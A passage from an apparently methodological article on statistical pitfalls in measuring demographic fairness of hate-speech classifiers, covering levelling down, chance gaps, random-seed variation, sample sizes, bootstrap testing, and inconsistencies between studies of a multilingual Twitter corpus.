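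Accuracy can also hide levelling down. In another test, Delaney and colleagues used Jigsaw comments that mention Christians, Muslims or other religious groups. After they set the thresholds for high accuracy and a small gap, the TPR gap fell from 7.3 points to 2.4 and accuracy rose from 75.0% to 89.2%, but balanced accuracy fell from 74.8% to 60.5%. Only 12% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be 88% accurate. These figures imply two changes that the TPR gap does not show: the classifier now caught about 23% of the toxic comments instead of 75%, and it wrongly flagged under 2% of the harmless comments instead of 25%. Some sites might consider this a good exchange.

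According to Delaney and colleagues, levelling down happens because these methods are designed to keep accuracy high while equalising a rate. When hateful texts are rare, missing more of them lowers accuracy only slightly, so this is often the way to equalise TPRs with the least loss of accuracy. They also show how to enforce equalized odds but strongly advise against doing so in practice. When only the thresholds are adjusted, the worst-served group typically gets a lower rate of one error but a higher rate of the other, while the other groups may do worse on both.

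*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls the underlying attitude "strict egalitarianism by default". Its objection that levelling down benefits nobody is convincing for missed abuse but a little weaker for false positives. If a forum removes twice as many harmless posts by older users as by younger ones, the older users' share of the discussion shrinks, and removing more posts by younger users would restore it. But removing fewer harmless posts by older users would also restore it, without taking down more of anyone's posts.

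### Fairness without much loss of accuracy

Classifiers with small gaps aren't always less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared the RNN with each of their other classifiers and found no significant correlation between differences in performance and differences in SUM-ED. They don't say which performance measure they used, and the correlation depends on which classifiers are included. With AUC as the measure and the mean of the age and gender SUM-EDs as the gap, the correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.65 across the 15 comparisons, so less accurate classifiers tended to look fairer. Without BERT, it is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten comparisons.

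The link between lower accuracy and smaller gaps comes entirely from BERT, which had the lowest AUC of the four classifiers in every language and the smallest age and gender gaps in every language except Portuguese. Among the classifiers that worked reasonably well, there is no sign that the more accurate ones were less fair.

Some methods also narrow gaps with little loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues' own method had an average gender gap of 0.036, compared with 0.111 for BERT models trained separately on each language, while the average AUC fell only from 0.782 to 0.776. In Spanish, the gap shrank from 0.180 to 0.021 and the AUC rose slightly, so the smaller gap can't be false fairness. In English, though, the gap grew from 0.050 to 0.062.

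In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on about 25,000 tweets in African American English and standard American English, with different weights on overall accuracy and on equal accuracy for the two dialects.

| Aim in training | Overall accuracy | African American English | Standard English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 92.0% | 88.1% | 94.3% | 6.1 points |
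| Both equally | 91.8% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 1.8 points |
| Equal accuracy only | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.1 points |

The gap almost disappears, while overall accuracy falls by half a point. A classifier that called every tweet hateful would be 83% accurate overall, with a gap of 21 points, so this classifier isn't simply doing that. About half of the narrowing comes from a 3.3-point rise in accuracy for African American English, and the rest from a 2.7-point fall for standard English.

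It is less clear whether speakers of African American English benefited. Annotators had labelled 97% of the tweets in that dialect hateful or offensive, so accuracy on them is almost the same as TPR. Judging by the figures, the last version flagged about 89% of them, compared with 86% for the first. If many of those labels reflect bias against the dialect, as the experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests, equalizing accuracy made the classifier reproduce that bias more closely. However, the FPR for African American English fell from 13.3% to 8.8% in the test data, while the FPR for standard English rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

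### Ways to expose a useless classifier

The simplest safeguard is to publish each group's results, as Czarnowska and colleagues recommend. For example, the accuracy and gap that Delaney and colleagues published for Italian are consistent with a classifier that catches about 21% of the hateful tweets by each gender, but also with one that catches about 79%. Publishing the two TPRs would show which is correct. However, reporting FPRs and TPRs for the two groups of each of four attributes takes 16 numbers per classifier, and ranking classifiers by those numbers requires deciding which ones matter most.

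Researchers can also compare gaps only between classifiers that are equally accurate. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure for matching classifiers when hateful texts are rare. On the Jigsaw comments about religion, a classifier with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 10% would have the same accuracy as a program that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy and AUC are better, because a program that gives every text the same answer scores 50% on both, whatever the base rate. Researchers can't use matching to judge a classifier that is much more accurate than all the others. Such a classifier may have a larger gap than the others and still make fewer mistakes on every group.

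Another option is to adjust the thresholds so that all classifiers flag the same share of texts, such as the share a site's moderators can review. This rules out classifiers that flag nothing or everything. Delaney and colleagues point out that the demographic parity gap tends towards zero as a classifier flags fewer texts, and fixing the share removes this distortion. If two groups write equally many posts and the classifier flags 1% of all posts, the gap can't exceed 2 points, even if every flagged post comes from the same group. But a classifier that flags a random 1% still has no gap, so researchers also need to compare how much hate speech each classifier catches. With the number of flags fixed, catching more hate speech in one group can mean leaving more of it online in another.

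An accuracy-fairness frontier shows many possible compromises between accuracy and a small gap. To draw one, a researcher tries many settings of a classifier, plots the accuracy and gap of each, and keeps those for which no other setting is at least as good on both and better on one. The three versions of BERT in the table above are points on such a frontier. A classifier is better than another if its frontier is better everywhere, but if the two frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much accuracy the reader would trade for a smaller gap, which the frontier can't determine. One end of a frontier may also be a program that flags nothing. In the data from Kher and colleagues, the four models that always output "not toxic" are on the frontier.

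Frontiers also become hard to calculate when there are many groups. Delaney and colleagues try every combination of thresholds, so 100 possible thresholds give 10,000 combinations for two groups but 10³² for the 16 groups that gender, age, country and ethnicity define together. A point on the frontier also may not give the same results on new texts. In one test on comments about Black and Asian people, the researchers aimed for a TPR gap below 5 points on the data used to choose the thresholds. On the test data, the gap was 0.4 points for one version of the method and 20.5 for another, though the test data had only 25 toxic comments about Asian people.

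*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* instead proposes a minimum rate for every group. A site could require, for example, that the classifier catch at least 70% of the hate speech against each group. This directs attention to the people the classifier serves worst. A program that flags nothing would fail, but one that flags everything would pass, so the site also needs a maximum FPR. If that were 15%, the classifier from the first section would fail on both groups, because it catches only 60% of the hateful texts in group A and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones in group B.

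Strict minimums can reduce accuracy. When Delaney and colleagues labelled features such as hair colour in photos of celebrities, raising the minimum TPR for each gender from 50% to 90% lowered average accuracy from 89.9% to 81.8%. A minimum also allows groups to have unequal TPRs above it, since 71% and 95% both meet a 70% requirement. A developer could even level down by letting the 95% fall to 70% if that raised overall accuracy. The toolkit has an optional setting that prevents this by allowing the share of texts flagged to rise but not fall, at the risk of more false positives.

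## How large must a difference between two models be to mean anything?

Even a classifier that treats two groups identically will almost always show a gap in measured error rates, because each group's rate comes from a limited sample of texts. Suppose a classifier's true FPR is 20% for both women and men, and the test data contain 100 harmless texts by each. By chance, it might flag 17 of the women's texts and 23 of the men's, a gap of 6 points.

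The standard error measures how large such luck typically is. For two groups with the same true rate r and n texts each, the standard error of the difference is:

**standard error = √(2 × r × (1 − r) ÷ n)**

The standard error here is 5.7 points. Chance differences favour women as often as men, so the signed differences would average zero over many samples. But FPED uses absolute differences, and the average absolute difference due to chance is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 4.5 points.

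Averaging four attributes doesn't remove this. If all four true gaps are zero, the expected average is still 4.5 points, because absolute values can't cancel. More texts do help:

| Harmless texts per group | Standard error | Expected gap if the true gap is 0 | Expected gap if the true gap is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3 points | 9.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
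| 1,600 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| 6,400 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

With 25 texts per group, a fair classifier and one with a 5-point gap get nearly the same score on average. The upward bias in the score fades once the true gap is well above the standard error, so it mostly affects classifiers that are fair or nearly fair. SUM-ED combines the biases from FPED and FNED. Errors in demographic labels make true gaps look smaller but don't reduce this upward bias.

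Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the problem affects every common way of summarising groups' results, including the highest rate minus the lowest. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into anywhere from 5 to 150 equal groups. The more groups there were, the more each summary exaggerated the inequality. An attribute with many groups can therefore look less fair than one with two, even if the classifier is equally fair on both.

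They also give a correction for the variance between groups, which is to subtract the average squared standard error of the groups' rates. With two groups, this amounts to:

**estimated squared gap = measured gap² − standard error²**

A measured gap of 10 points with a standard error of 5.7 becomes 8.2 points after correction. With the same standard error, a measured gap of 4.5 points gives a negative corrected square, which means the data contain no sign of a gap. To combine attributes, a researcher can average the corrected squares and then take the square root. Replacing negative squares with zero before averaging would bring back part of the upward bias.

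### Which gaps in the Twitter corpus exceed chance?

Huang and colleagues reported their gaps without standard errors or intervals, but the corpus's size allows rough estimates of both. They tested on 15% of the tweets in each language.

For Portuguese, the four classifiers were tested on about 280 tweets. The published accuracies and F-scores imply that about 110 of these were hateful, and that the classifiers missed about two thirds of the hateful ones on average. If each group wrote half of the hateful tweets, classifiers with no true gap between groups would still have an average FNED of about 0.07 by chance. The 16 published values, for four classifiers and four attributes, average 0.064, so they show no sign that any classifier missed more hate speech from one group than another.

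The published FPEDs for Portuguese average 0.063, somewhat more than the 0.04 or so that chance would produce. BERT's FPED for ethnicity, 0.186, is more than three standard errors from zero, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

The English test set has about 12,500 tweets, so chance alone should produce FPR gaps below 0.01. The age FPEDs of the three classifiers that worked well were far larger, between 0.083 and 0.118. But a real gap between groups doesn't make the ranking of the classifiers reliable. The standard error of the difference between two classifiers' mean SUM-EDs is roughly 0.01, if their errors are independent. Logistic regression (0.099) and the RNN (0.096) are therefore effectively tied, and the CNN's 0.084 is only weak evidence that it is fairer than either.

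In Italian, only 1.8% of the authors count as non-white, which leaves about 15 test tweets, three of them hateful. The FNR for this group can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's result must be to be statistically significant at a given group size, and points out that with only a few texts, even the most extreme result may not be enough. If a classifier misses half of all hateful tweets, for example, missing all three here would not be significant, because the chance of that is one in eight, well above the usual 5% limit.

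Delaney and colleagues published counts for each group in their version of the corpus, but these are unreliable, so it is safer to count group sizes in the data for such calculations. For ethnicity in Italian, the table lists three hateful tweets by the smaller group for training, one for validation and none for testing. But it gives that group 541 of about 1,660 training tweets, a third of the total instead of 1.8%. The number 541 appears again under gender and age, so it was probably copied. Another of their tables lists 11,782 Polish training tweets, more than the 10,919 in the whole Polish corpus.

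### When a few people write most of the texts

The standard errors above assume that every tweet is independent evidence. That is badly wrong for Polish, where 86 accounts wrote all 10,919 tweets. If a classifier misreads a person's sarcasm in one tweet, it will probably misread it in others.

Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

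Here m is the number of texts per author, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike the classifier's mistakes are on two texts by the same author than on two texts by different authors. The Polish test set has about 1,640 tweets, or 19 per account. If ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,640 tweets give only as much information as about 590 independent ones, and the standard errors are 1.7 times as large. The design effect would be larger if some accounts tweeted much more than others. About 10% of the Polish accounts count as non-white, so a Polish ethnicity gap would depend on around nine people.

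Clustering matters much less when most authors contribute one or two texts. The English data averages 1.3 tweets per user, but a few authors wrote most of the hateful tweets in one of the original datasets.

### The same model, trained again

Luck also comes from training, and a larger test set can't remove it. Training a language model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. To test how much the seed affects fairness, Baldini and colleagues trained 14 language models with 11 seeds each. The models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to DeBERTa-large, with 400 million. They were trained to recognise toxic text in Jigsaw's competition data and in HateXplain, which contains about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab.

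They grouped texts broadly by the topic mentioned, comparing texts that mention religion with texts that don't, and did the same for race and gender. They measured unfairness with the maximum version of the equalized odds gap.

On Jigsaw's data, changing only the seed moved the gap by up to 0.05. On HateXplain, it moved the religion gap by 0.15 or more for several models. DeBERTa-large's gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30, although its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. Depending on the seed, its gap was among the best or the worst of the models. When Baldini and colleagues compared single runs of the 14 models on HateXplain, the largest and smallest gaps differed by only about 0.15, less than the range for DeBERTa-large alone.

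Small groups probably made this worse. The HateXplain test set has 468 posts that mention religion. If half of them are harmless, changing the decisions on 44 of those 234 harmless posts could move the FPR gap by 0.19.

Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but size accounted for only about 13% of the variation on Jigsaw's data (correlation −0.357) and 4% on HateXplain (−0.188). Baldini and colleagues report p-values of 0.000005 and 0.017, but they seem to have counted every run as a separate observation when there were only 14 models. The evidence for even a weak effect is therefore less solid than the p-values imply.

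On Jigsaw's data, the gap generally kept shrinking with more training examples, even after accuracy had stopped improving. On the much smaller HateXplain, the gap went up and down without a clear trend.

A developer who trained DeBERTa-large with 11 random seeds and published only the fairest result could report 0.11 without having made the method any fairer. Readers could not detect this from the model's accuracy.

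### Do current models vary as much?

Baldini and colleagues tested only models from 2021 or earlier. The closest recent repeat is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) retrained parts of Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, with up to six random seeds. They also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio, to compare the effect of compression with that of the seed.

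Their main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest word error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall rate. The seed accounted for 85% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8%, whereas compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the gender and age gaps. The six versions' overall word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on test recordings similar to the training data. The seed can therefore also affect gaps in newer models and in tasks other than toxicity detection, but the size of its effect depends on the attribute.

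In one study, nearly quadrupling the number of recordings in a test of accents cut sampling uncertainty ninefold but hardly changed the variation between random seeds. When the models were instead trained on about twice as much speech, which was also more varied, seeds mattered less than compression on most measures.

For two models trained once each, Ginjala and colleagues say the difference must exceed 2.77 times the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.30 for their ethnicity gap. The factor is 1.96 × √2 because both models' results vary with the seed. For DeBERTa-large on HateXplain, a range of 0.19 over 11 seeds suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06, so two such models would have to differ by about 0.17. That is an extreme example, and Ginjala and colleagues warn that their seed estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude because they rest on six runs.

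Many current classifiers are general-purpose language models not trained specifically for moderation, and their results also vary with the wording of the prompt. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with many versions of each prompt. In a political questionnaire, the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format strongly affected the models' apparent positions. In hate-speech detection, giving a model a political persona had only a modest effect compared with the size of the model and the group the text was about. This is mildly reassuring, but a persona is only one part of a prompt, so a fairness gap measured with one prompt should count as the result of a single run.

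Even running the same model with different numerical settings can change a fairness verdict when the gap is close to the limit. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) checked 60 verdicts on whether a fairness gap was within a limit of 0.05. Changing the numerical settings reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts where the gap's 95% interval included 0.05, and none of the other 43. Reporting the intervals would therefore have warned readers about all 6 verdicts that changed.

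### How many texts are enough?

A standard formula gives the number of texts needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap d at the usual 5% level:

**texts per group ≈ 15.7 × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²**

For an error rate r of about 20%, this gives:

| True gap | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 250 |
| 5 points | 1,000 |
| 2 points | 6,300 |
| 1 point | 25,000 |

Only harmless texts can be used to measure an FPR gap, and only hateful texts an FNR gap. If 10% of a group's texts are hateful, detecting a 5-point FNR gap takes about 10,000 texts from each group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that two language models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Detecting gaps of those sizes with ordinary posts instead of identical sentences would take about 360 and 1,300 hateful posts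 per group, respectively.

The smaller group limits what a test can detect. With 100 harmless texts in each group, the standard error was 5.7 points. Adding 9,900 texts to one group lowers it to 4.0 points, as does adding 100 to each. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) defines the sample size of an audit as the minimum number from each group, not the total.

Significance therefore depends on group size as well as on unfairness, so attributes with large groups are more likely to show significant gaps. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested this on artificial medical data with 15 attributes. The number of significant results for an attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its equalized odds gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap detectable in the data.

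With too few texts, even the direction of a gap is unreliable. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) studies classifiers that predict people's occupations from text. The TPR gap between women and men for surgeons usually pointed one way but sometimes reversed when the classifiers were trained on samples of 10,000 or 20,000 texts. For small datasets, the study recommends the demographic parity gap because this metric uses more of the data. The resulting estimate is steadier, but it doesn't measure whether the error rates are equal.

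Word-swap tests need fewer texts because each sentence is compared with its own copy, but only the pairs in which the classifier's decision changes are informative. According to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models, if 9 of 50 pairs get different decisions, the test reliably detects a bias only when about 91% of those differences go against the same group, and detecting a 75:25 split takes about 30 such pairs.

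### A procedure for comparing two models

The following steps compare the average across-attribute bias of two classifiers, but they work for any aggregate unfairness score.

1. Choose the score, the groups and the smallest difference that would matter before looking at any results. Then count the hateful texts, harmless texts and authors in each group. *Same Model, Different People* calculates error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including 30 positives and 30 negatives. This is a low bar, since with 30 harmless texts per group and an FPR of 20%, the standard error is still 10 points.

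2. Train each model with several seeds, or run it with several equivalent prompts. Calculate the score for every run and average the runs. Five seeds reduce the luck in the average by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Publish the range too.

3. Estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test set. Pick authors at random from the test data, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and include all the texts of each chosen author. Calculate both models' scores on this new set and subtract one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

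4. Find out what score a fair classifier would get by chance. Shuffle the demographic labels among the authors, keep each model's decisions as they are, and recalculate the score. The average over many shuffles is the baseline for zero bias.

5. Correct for the number of comparisons.

In step 3, using the same texts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because a batch of difficult tweets affects both scores. If each score has a standard error of 0.010 and the scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.006, compared with 0.014 for separate test sets.

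The bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from the choice of test texts. To include variation from training, a researcher can also pick training seeds at random in each repetition, although using only a handful of seeds will understate that variation. Ginjala and colleagues prefer to report the two sources separately, which shows whether more texts or more seeds would help.

Morina and colleagues point out that some bootstrap samples may contain nobody from a small group, which leaves that group's error rate undefined. They suggest a Bayesian estimate, which combines the counts with a prior assumption about the rate. If a classifier misses one of three hateful tweets and the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the 95% interval for the FNR runs from 7% to 81%, because three tweets reveal so little about the rate.

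A bootstrap interval for a single model's absolute gap is also misleading. An absolute value can't be negative, so the interval nearly always lies above zero, even for a fair classifier. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and calculated 95% intervals for the variance between groups. None of the 1,000 intervals included the true value of zero. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, and when they corrected for both, more than 99% of the intervals included zero. For one attribute with two groups, bootstrapping the signed difference is enough.

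The baseline in step 4 is necessary because two fair classifiers can have different gaps by chance. With 100 harmless texts per group, the expected gap is 4.5 points for a fair classifier with an FPR of 20%, but only 1.1 points for one with an FPR of 1%. A classifier that rarely flags texts looks fairer just because its chance gap is smaller, and you can't tell this from the interval in step 3.

When shuffling demographic labels, researchers must give all of an author's texts the same new label, and they should keep each author's four attributes together to preserve any correlation between them. Roy and colleagues shuffle separately among positive and negative cases, because equalized odds compares groups within each true label. When authors have written both hateful and harmless texts, researchers can shuffle among authors with similar numbers of each.

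Suppose a classifier scores 0.060 on four attributes, with an FPR of about 20% and 100 harmless texts per group. The baseline would average 0.045, and about 5% of the shuffles would exceed 0.076. A score of 0.060 would therefore be ordinary for a fair classifier, but it doesn't prove that this one is fair. In simulations with 500 cases, *FairTree* (2026) found that a permutation test, which uses this kind of shuffling, often missed real differences, whatever the size of the minority group.

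Step 5 matters because some of many tests will come out significant by chance. Huang and colleagues published 64 SUM-EDs. If all their classifiers were fair, about three of the 64 would be significant at the 5% level. Comparing every pair among the 14 models of Baldini and colleagues takes 91 tests, and four or five would be significant by chance if the models were equally fair. Ginjala and colleagues and Roy and colleagues both use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ m, and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, along with all smaller ones. With four tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375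 and 0.05, so the first three are significant.

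## When can scores from different studies be compared?

Readers can directly compare unfairness scores from two papers only if both scores measure the same kind of error, on similar texts and groups, in classifiers that work. Four studies of Huang and colleagues' corpus show how rarely scores meet these conditions.

*Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (Shao, Ziser and colleagues, 2025), the most recent of the four, presents a method meant to remove demographic information from a language model's internal representation of a text.

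| Study | Measure | Models | Data split | Tweets without a demographic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | FPED, FNED and SUM-ED, as fractions | Logistic regression, CNN, RNN, BERT | Random 70/15/15 | Not stated |
| Lin and colleagues | FPED only, as a fraction | Multilingual BERT | Not stated | Not stated |
| Delaney and colleagues | TPR gap, in percentage points | BERT | English gender: 41,200 training, 7,008 validation, 6,927 test | Dropped |
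| Shao and colleagues | TPR gap, in percentage points | Multilingual BERT and seven LLaMA and Mistral models | English gender: 31,691 training, 6,774 validation, 8,746 test | Apparently dropped |

Lin and colleagues don't describe how they split their data, but their Spanish accuracies all fit a test set of 739 tweets, and their Portuguese ones a test set of 285. The other two recent studies have only 410 Spanish and 163 Portuguese test tweets with a gender label, so more than 40% of Lin and colleagues' test tweets in each language probably have no gender label. If those tweets also count towards the overall FPR, they can inflate FPED.

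### Comparing like with like

With two groups, FNED equals the TPR gap, so three of the studies can share a scale. These are their TPR gaps for English, in percentage points, before any attempt to make the classifiers fairer:

| Classifier | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, Huang and colleagues | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Multilingual BERT, Shao and colleagues | 9.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
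| BERT, Delaney and colleagues | 12.5 | 5.1 | 10.2 | 8.6 | 9.1 |

The means differ by a factor of four, although they come from the same corpus and language and use nominally the same measure. The FPR gaps are closer. The mean FPED across age, gender and ethnicity is 0.066 for the English BERT of Lin and colleagues, and between 0.056 and 0.079 for the three classifiers of Huang and colleagues that worked well.

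The training method may explain part of the difference in TPR gaps. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer category, which in this corpus is hate speech. This tends to make a classifier flag more tweets, as a lower threshold would. If it then catches nearly all the hate speech from both groups, the TPR gap must be small.

The definition of the gap may also matter. Shao and colleagues define it as the difference in TPR "conditioned on the true class". They use the same measure for predicting people's professions, so they must combine the gaps for 28 professions in some way. If they also combined the hateful and harmless classes, their "TPR gap" would include the FPR gap. The root mean square of the RNN's FNED and FPED is 8.8 points for age, 4.0 for gender, 4.6 for country and 4.5 for ethnicity. These are close to Shao and colleagues' figures, except for country. But Delaney and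 colleagues' gaps are even larger, so the definition can't be the whole explanation.

Gender scores can be compared more closely in Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. In these languages, the two studies that report TPR gaps have matching counts of test tweets for each gender, so they almost certainly used the same tweets.

| Language | Test tweets | TPR gap, Delaney and colleagues | TPR gap, Shao and colleagues | Accuracy in the two studies |
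|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1,446 | 21.4 points | 11.6 points | 89.6%, 88.2% |
| Spanish | 410 | 9.4 points | 3.6 points | 69.8%, 63.7% |
| Portuguese | 163 | 17.3 points | 12.0 points | 60.7%, 61.3% |

Even here, the gaps differ by 5 to 10 points, though most of that could be chance. One gender wrote only 13 of the hateful Polish test tweets, so a different decision on one tweet changes that group's TPR by 7.7 points.

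### Two results for BERT

The largest disagreement is about BERT. On English tweets, the age FPED is 0.012 for the near-chance classifier of Huang and colleagues and 0.098 for the working one of Lin and colleagues. Their training differed in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues' BERT | Lin and colleagues' BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model for English | English BERT | Multilingual BERT |
| Learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |
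| Passes through the training data | 4 | 10 |
| Longest input | 40 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Extra copies of tweets from the rarer category | Yes | Not mentioned |

None of these differences obviously explains an AUC near chance. Delaney and colleagues also used the lower learning rate, with ten passes, and their BERT was 84% accurate in English. Four passes through some 58,000 tweets should normally be enough for BERT to learn the task. A mistake in the code seems more likely to me, but the published description doesn't show one.

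BERT as released doesn't detect hate speech. It becomes a hate-speech classifier only after further training, and its error rates depend on the training tweets, the settings, the random seed and the threshold. When Lin and colleagues added tweets in four other languages to the training data, for example, the English ethnicity gap rose from 0.049 to 0.056. So neither 0.012 nor 0.098 is "the bias of BERT". The 0.098 figure is more informative about working classifiers, but it still describes one training run.

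### Removing demographic information across languages

IMSAE, a method from Shao and colleagues, starts with a language model's representation of each tweet, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. It finds the direction in which these points vary most closely with an attribute, such as the author's gender, and removes that direction. It then repeats this with other combinations of languages, because a direction calculated from all languages together can leave some information about gender in each one. A classifier uses the remaining information to label the tweet as hateful or not.

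Here are the TPR gaps for multilingual BERT before and after IMSAE, in percentage points:

| Language | Ethnicity | Gender | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.1 | 9.1 → 0.1 | 6.7 → 0.1 |
| Spanish | 10.2 → 8.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 12.9 → 6.6 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Italian | – | 2.1 → 1.3 | 3.6 → 2.9 | 1.7 → 0.6 |
| Polish | 6.2 → 0.0 | 11.6 → 0.0 | 8.8 → 0.0 | – |
| Portuguese | 1.0 → 12.3 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 17.6 → 13.8 | 5.1 → 0.9 |

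The average of the 18 gaps fell from 7.0 points to 3.8. Erasing with data from the target language alone lowered it only to 6.1, and using only data from the other four languages lowered it to 4.6. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points and sometimes rose. In Portuguese, though, the average gap across the four attributes grew from 8.9 points to 10.4.

The gaps in the English results look suspiciously small. With roughly 1,400 to 1,800 hateful test tweets by each gender, even a perfectly fair classifier would typically show a gap of about 1 point by chance, so four gaps of 0.1 or less would be extremely unlikely. The accuracy of 82–87% rules out a classifier that flags nothing, so something else must explain the small gaps. Each group's TPR would help readers check these results, but the paper gives only the gaps.

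The method also reduced gaps much less for the seven LLaMA and Mistral models than for multilingual BERT. Their average age gap fell from 10.0 to 9.4 points, and 15 of the 35 individual gaps grew. Their average country gap, excluding Polish, fell from 8.3 to 7.3 points, and 9 of the 28 individual gaps grew. Shao and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which fits multilingual BERT much better than the newer models. A later study that compared its results with those of IMSAE would need to specify the model.

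### Other reasons why scores don't match

**Thresholds.** Two studies can run the same model on the same tweets and still get different gaps because they chose different thresholds.

The base rate for a whole corpus, meaning the share of its tweets that are hateful, may not apply to the test set. Delaney and colleagues' accuracy of 61% on Portuguese tweets is a little better than a program that flags nothing would achieve, because nearly half of their test tweets are hateful. At the 20.5% base rate that Huang and colleagues give for Portuguese, such a program would be about 80% accurate, and 61% would seem far worse.

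Scores may not be comparable if studies divide people into different groups. In Huang and colleagues' corpus, the main country depends on the language, but Shao and colleagues describe the two groups as US and non-US. If they applied that split to every language, their Italian "country gap" compares different people than one based on the corpus's main country for Italian. Studies can also use the four original ethnic categories instead of the binary ones, because Huang and colleagues kept both. FPED can be higher with four groups than with two, even when the predictions are the same.

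Delaney and colleagues print BERT's gender gap on Polish tweets (21.4 points) beside its religion gap on English comments (7.3 points). The gender gap is between groups of authors and the religion gap is between groups of people mentioned in the comments, so the smaller number doesn't mean that BERT is fairer about religion.

A study that reports a multilingual score needs to state which languages the score covers and whether it averaged or pooled them. In Lin and colleagues' results, the choice between averaging and pooling is enough to halve the mean gap. The mix of languages in the training data also matters.

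**Refusals.** A language model asked to label a hateful text may refuse, or give an answer that the researchers' software can't read as yes or no. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless texts about each of two groups. It refuses to label 20 about group A and 120 about group B, and flags 10% of the rest as hateful for each group.

| Treatment of refusals | FPR, group A | FPR, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
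| Leave them out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| Count them as harmless | 9.8% | 8.8% | 1 point |
| Count them as hateful | 11.8% | 20.8% | 9 points |

The right choice depends on what a site would do with a text that the model refuses to classify. If the site would hold the text back until a moderator reads it, counting the refusal as a flag is the most realistic. Leaving refusals out hides that the model fails to answer six times as often on texts about group B. This problem doesn't affect Shao and colleagues' results, because they trained a classifier on the models' internal representations instead of prompting the models for answers.

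### Errors in the published tables

In Huang and colleagues' results, 62 of the 64 SUM-EDs equal FNED plus FPED, apart from rounding. The two exceptions are both gender scores for logistic regression. The Spanish score, mentioned earlier, is 0.100 too high, and the Polish score is 0.309 instead of 0.311.

The Spanish error changes how logistic regression compares with the CNN. With the printed value, logistic regression has a mean SUM-ED of 0.206 across the four attributes, clearly worse than the CNN's 0.175. The recomputed value lowers that mean to 0.181, nearly the same as the CNN's. Recomputing the sum is the best a reader can do, but it assumes that the printed components are right. If the FNED should have been 0.231 instead of 0.131, the printed sum would be correct.

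The later papers have problems too:

- In one table, Delaney and colleagues list results for four attributes without naming the language. The gender row repeats their Polish result. The country row can't be Polish, because only two of the Polish test tweets with a country label are hateful, and the accuracies for country, age and ethnicity fit English best. Averaging the four original gaps as printed gives 13.2 points. With the English gender gap, as in the comparison earlier in this section, the mean is 9.1.
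- For Polish and gender, the same paper reports that the toolkit reduced the TPR gap from 21.4 points to 8.5 in one place and to 10.1 in another, without explaining the difference.
- Shao and colleagues write that IMSAE reduced the ethnicity gap in Spanish by 6.2 points. Their table shows that figure for Polish, and a reduction of 1.7 for Spanish.
- All eight of Shao and colleagues' models have a Polish country gap of 0.0 and an accuracy of 99.6%. That is exactly the accuracy of a program that flags nothing when 2 of 471 tweets are hateful. They leave this result out of their main table but include it in the appendix, where a reader might mistake it for perfect fairness.

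### What a study should publish

Most of these problems would disappear if every study published the following:

1. **Four counts for each group and language:** hateful texts flagged, hateful texts missed, harmless texts flagged and harmless texts passed. Four attributes with two groups each need 32 numbers per language. From these, readers can calculate the base rates, the precision and every gap in error rates within an attribute.
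2. **The groups:** how the researchers assigned texts to them, any cut-offs, the number of authors in each group, and how many texts had no label and what happened to them.
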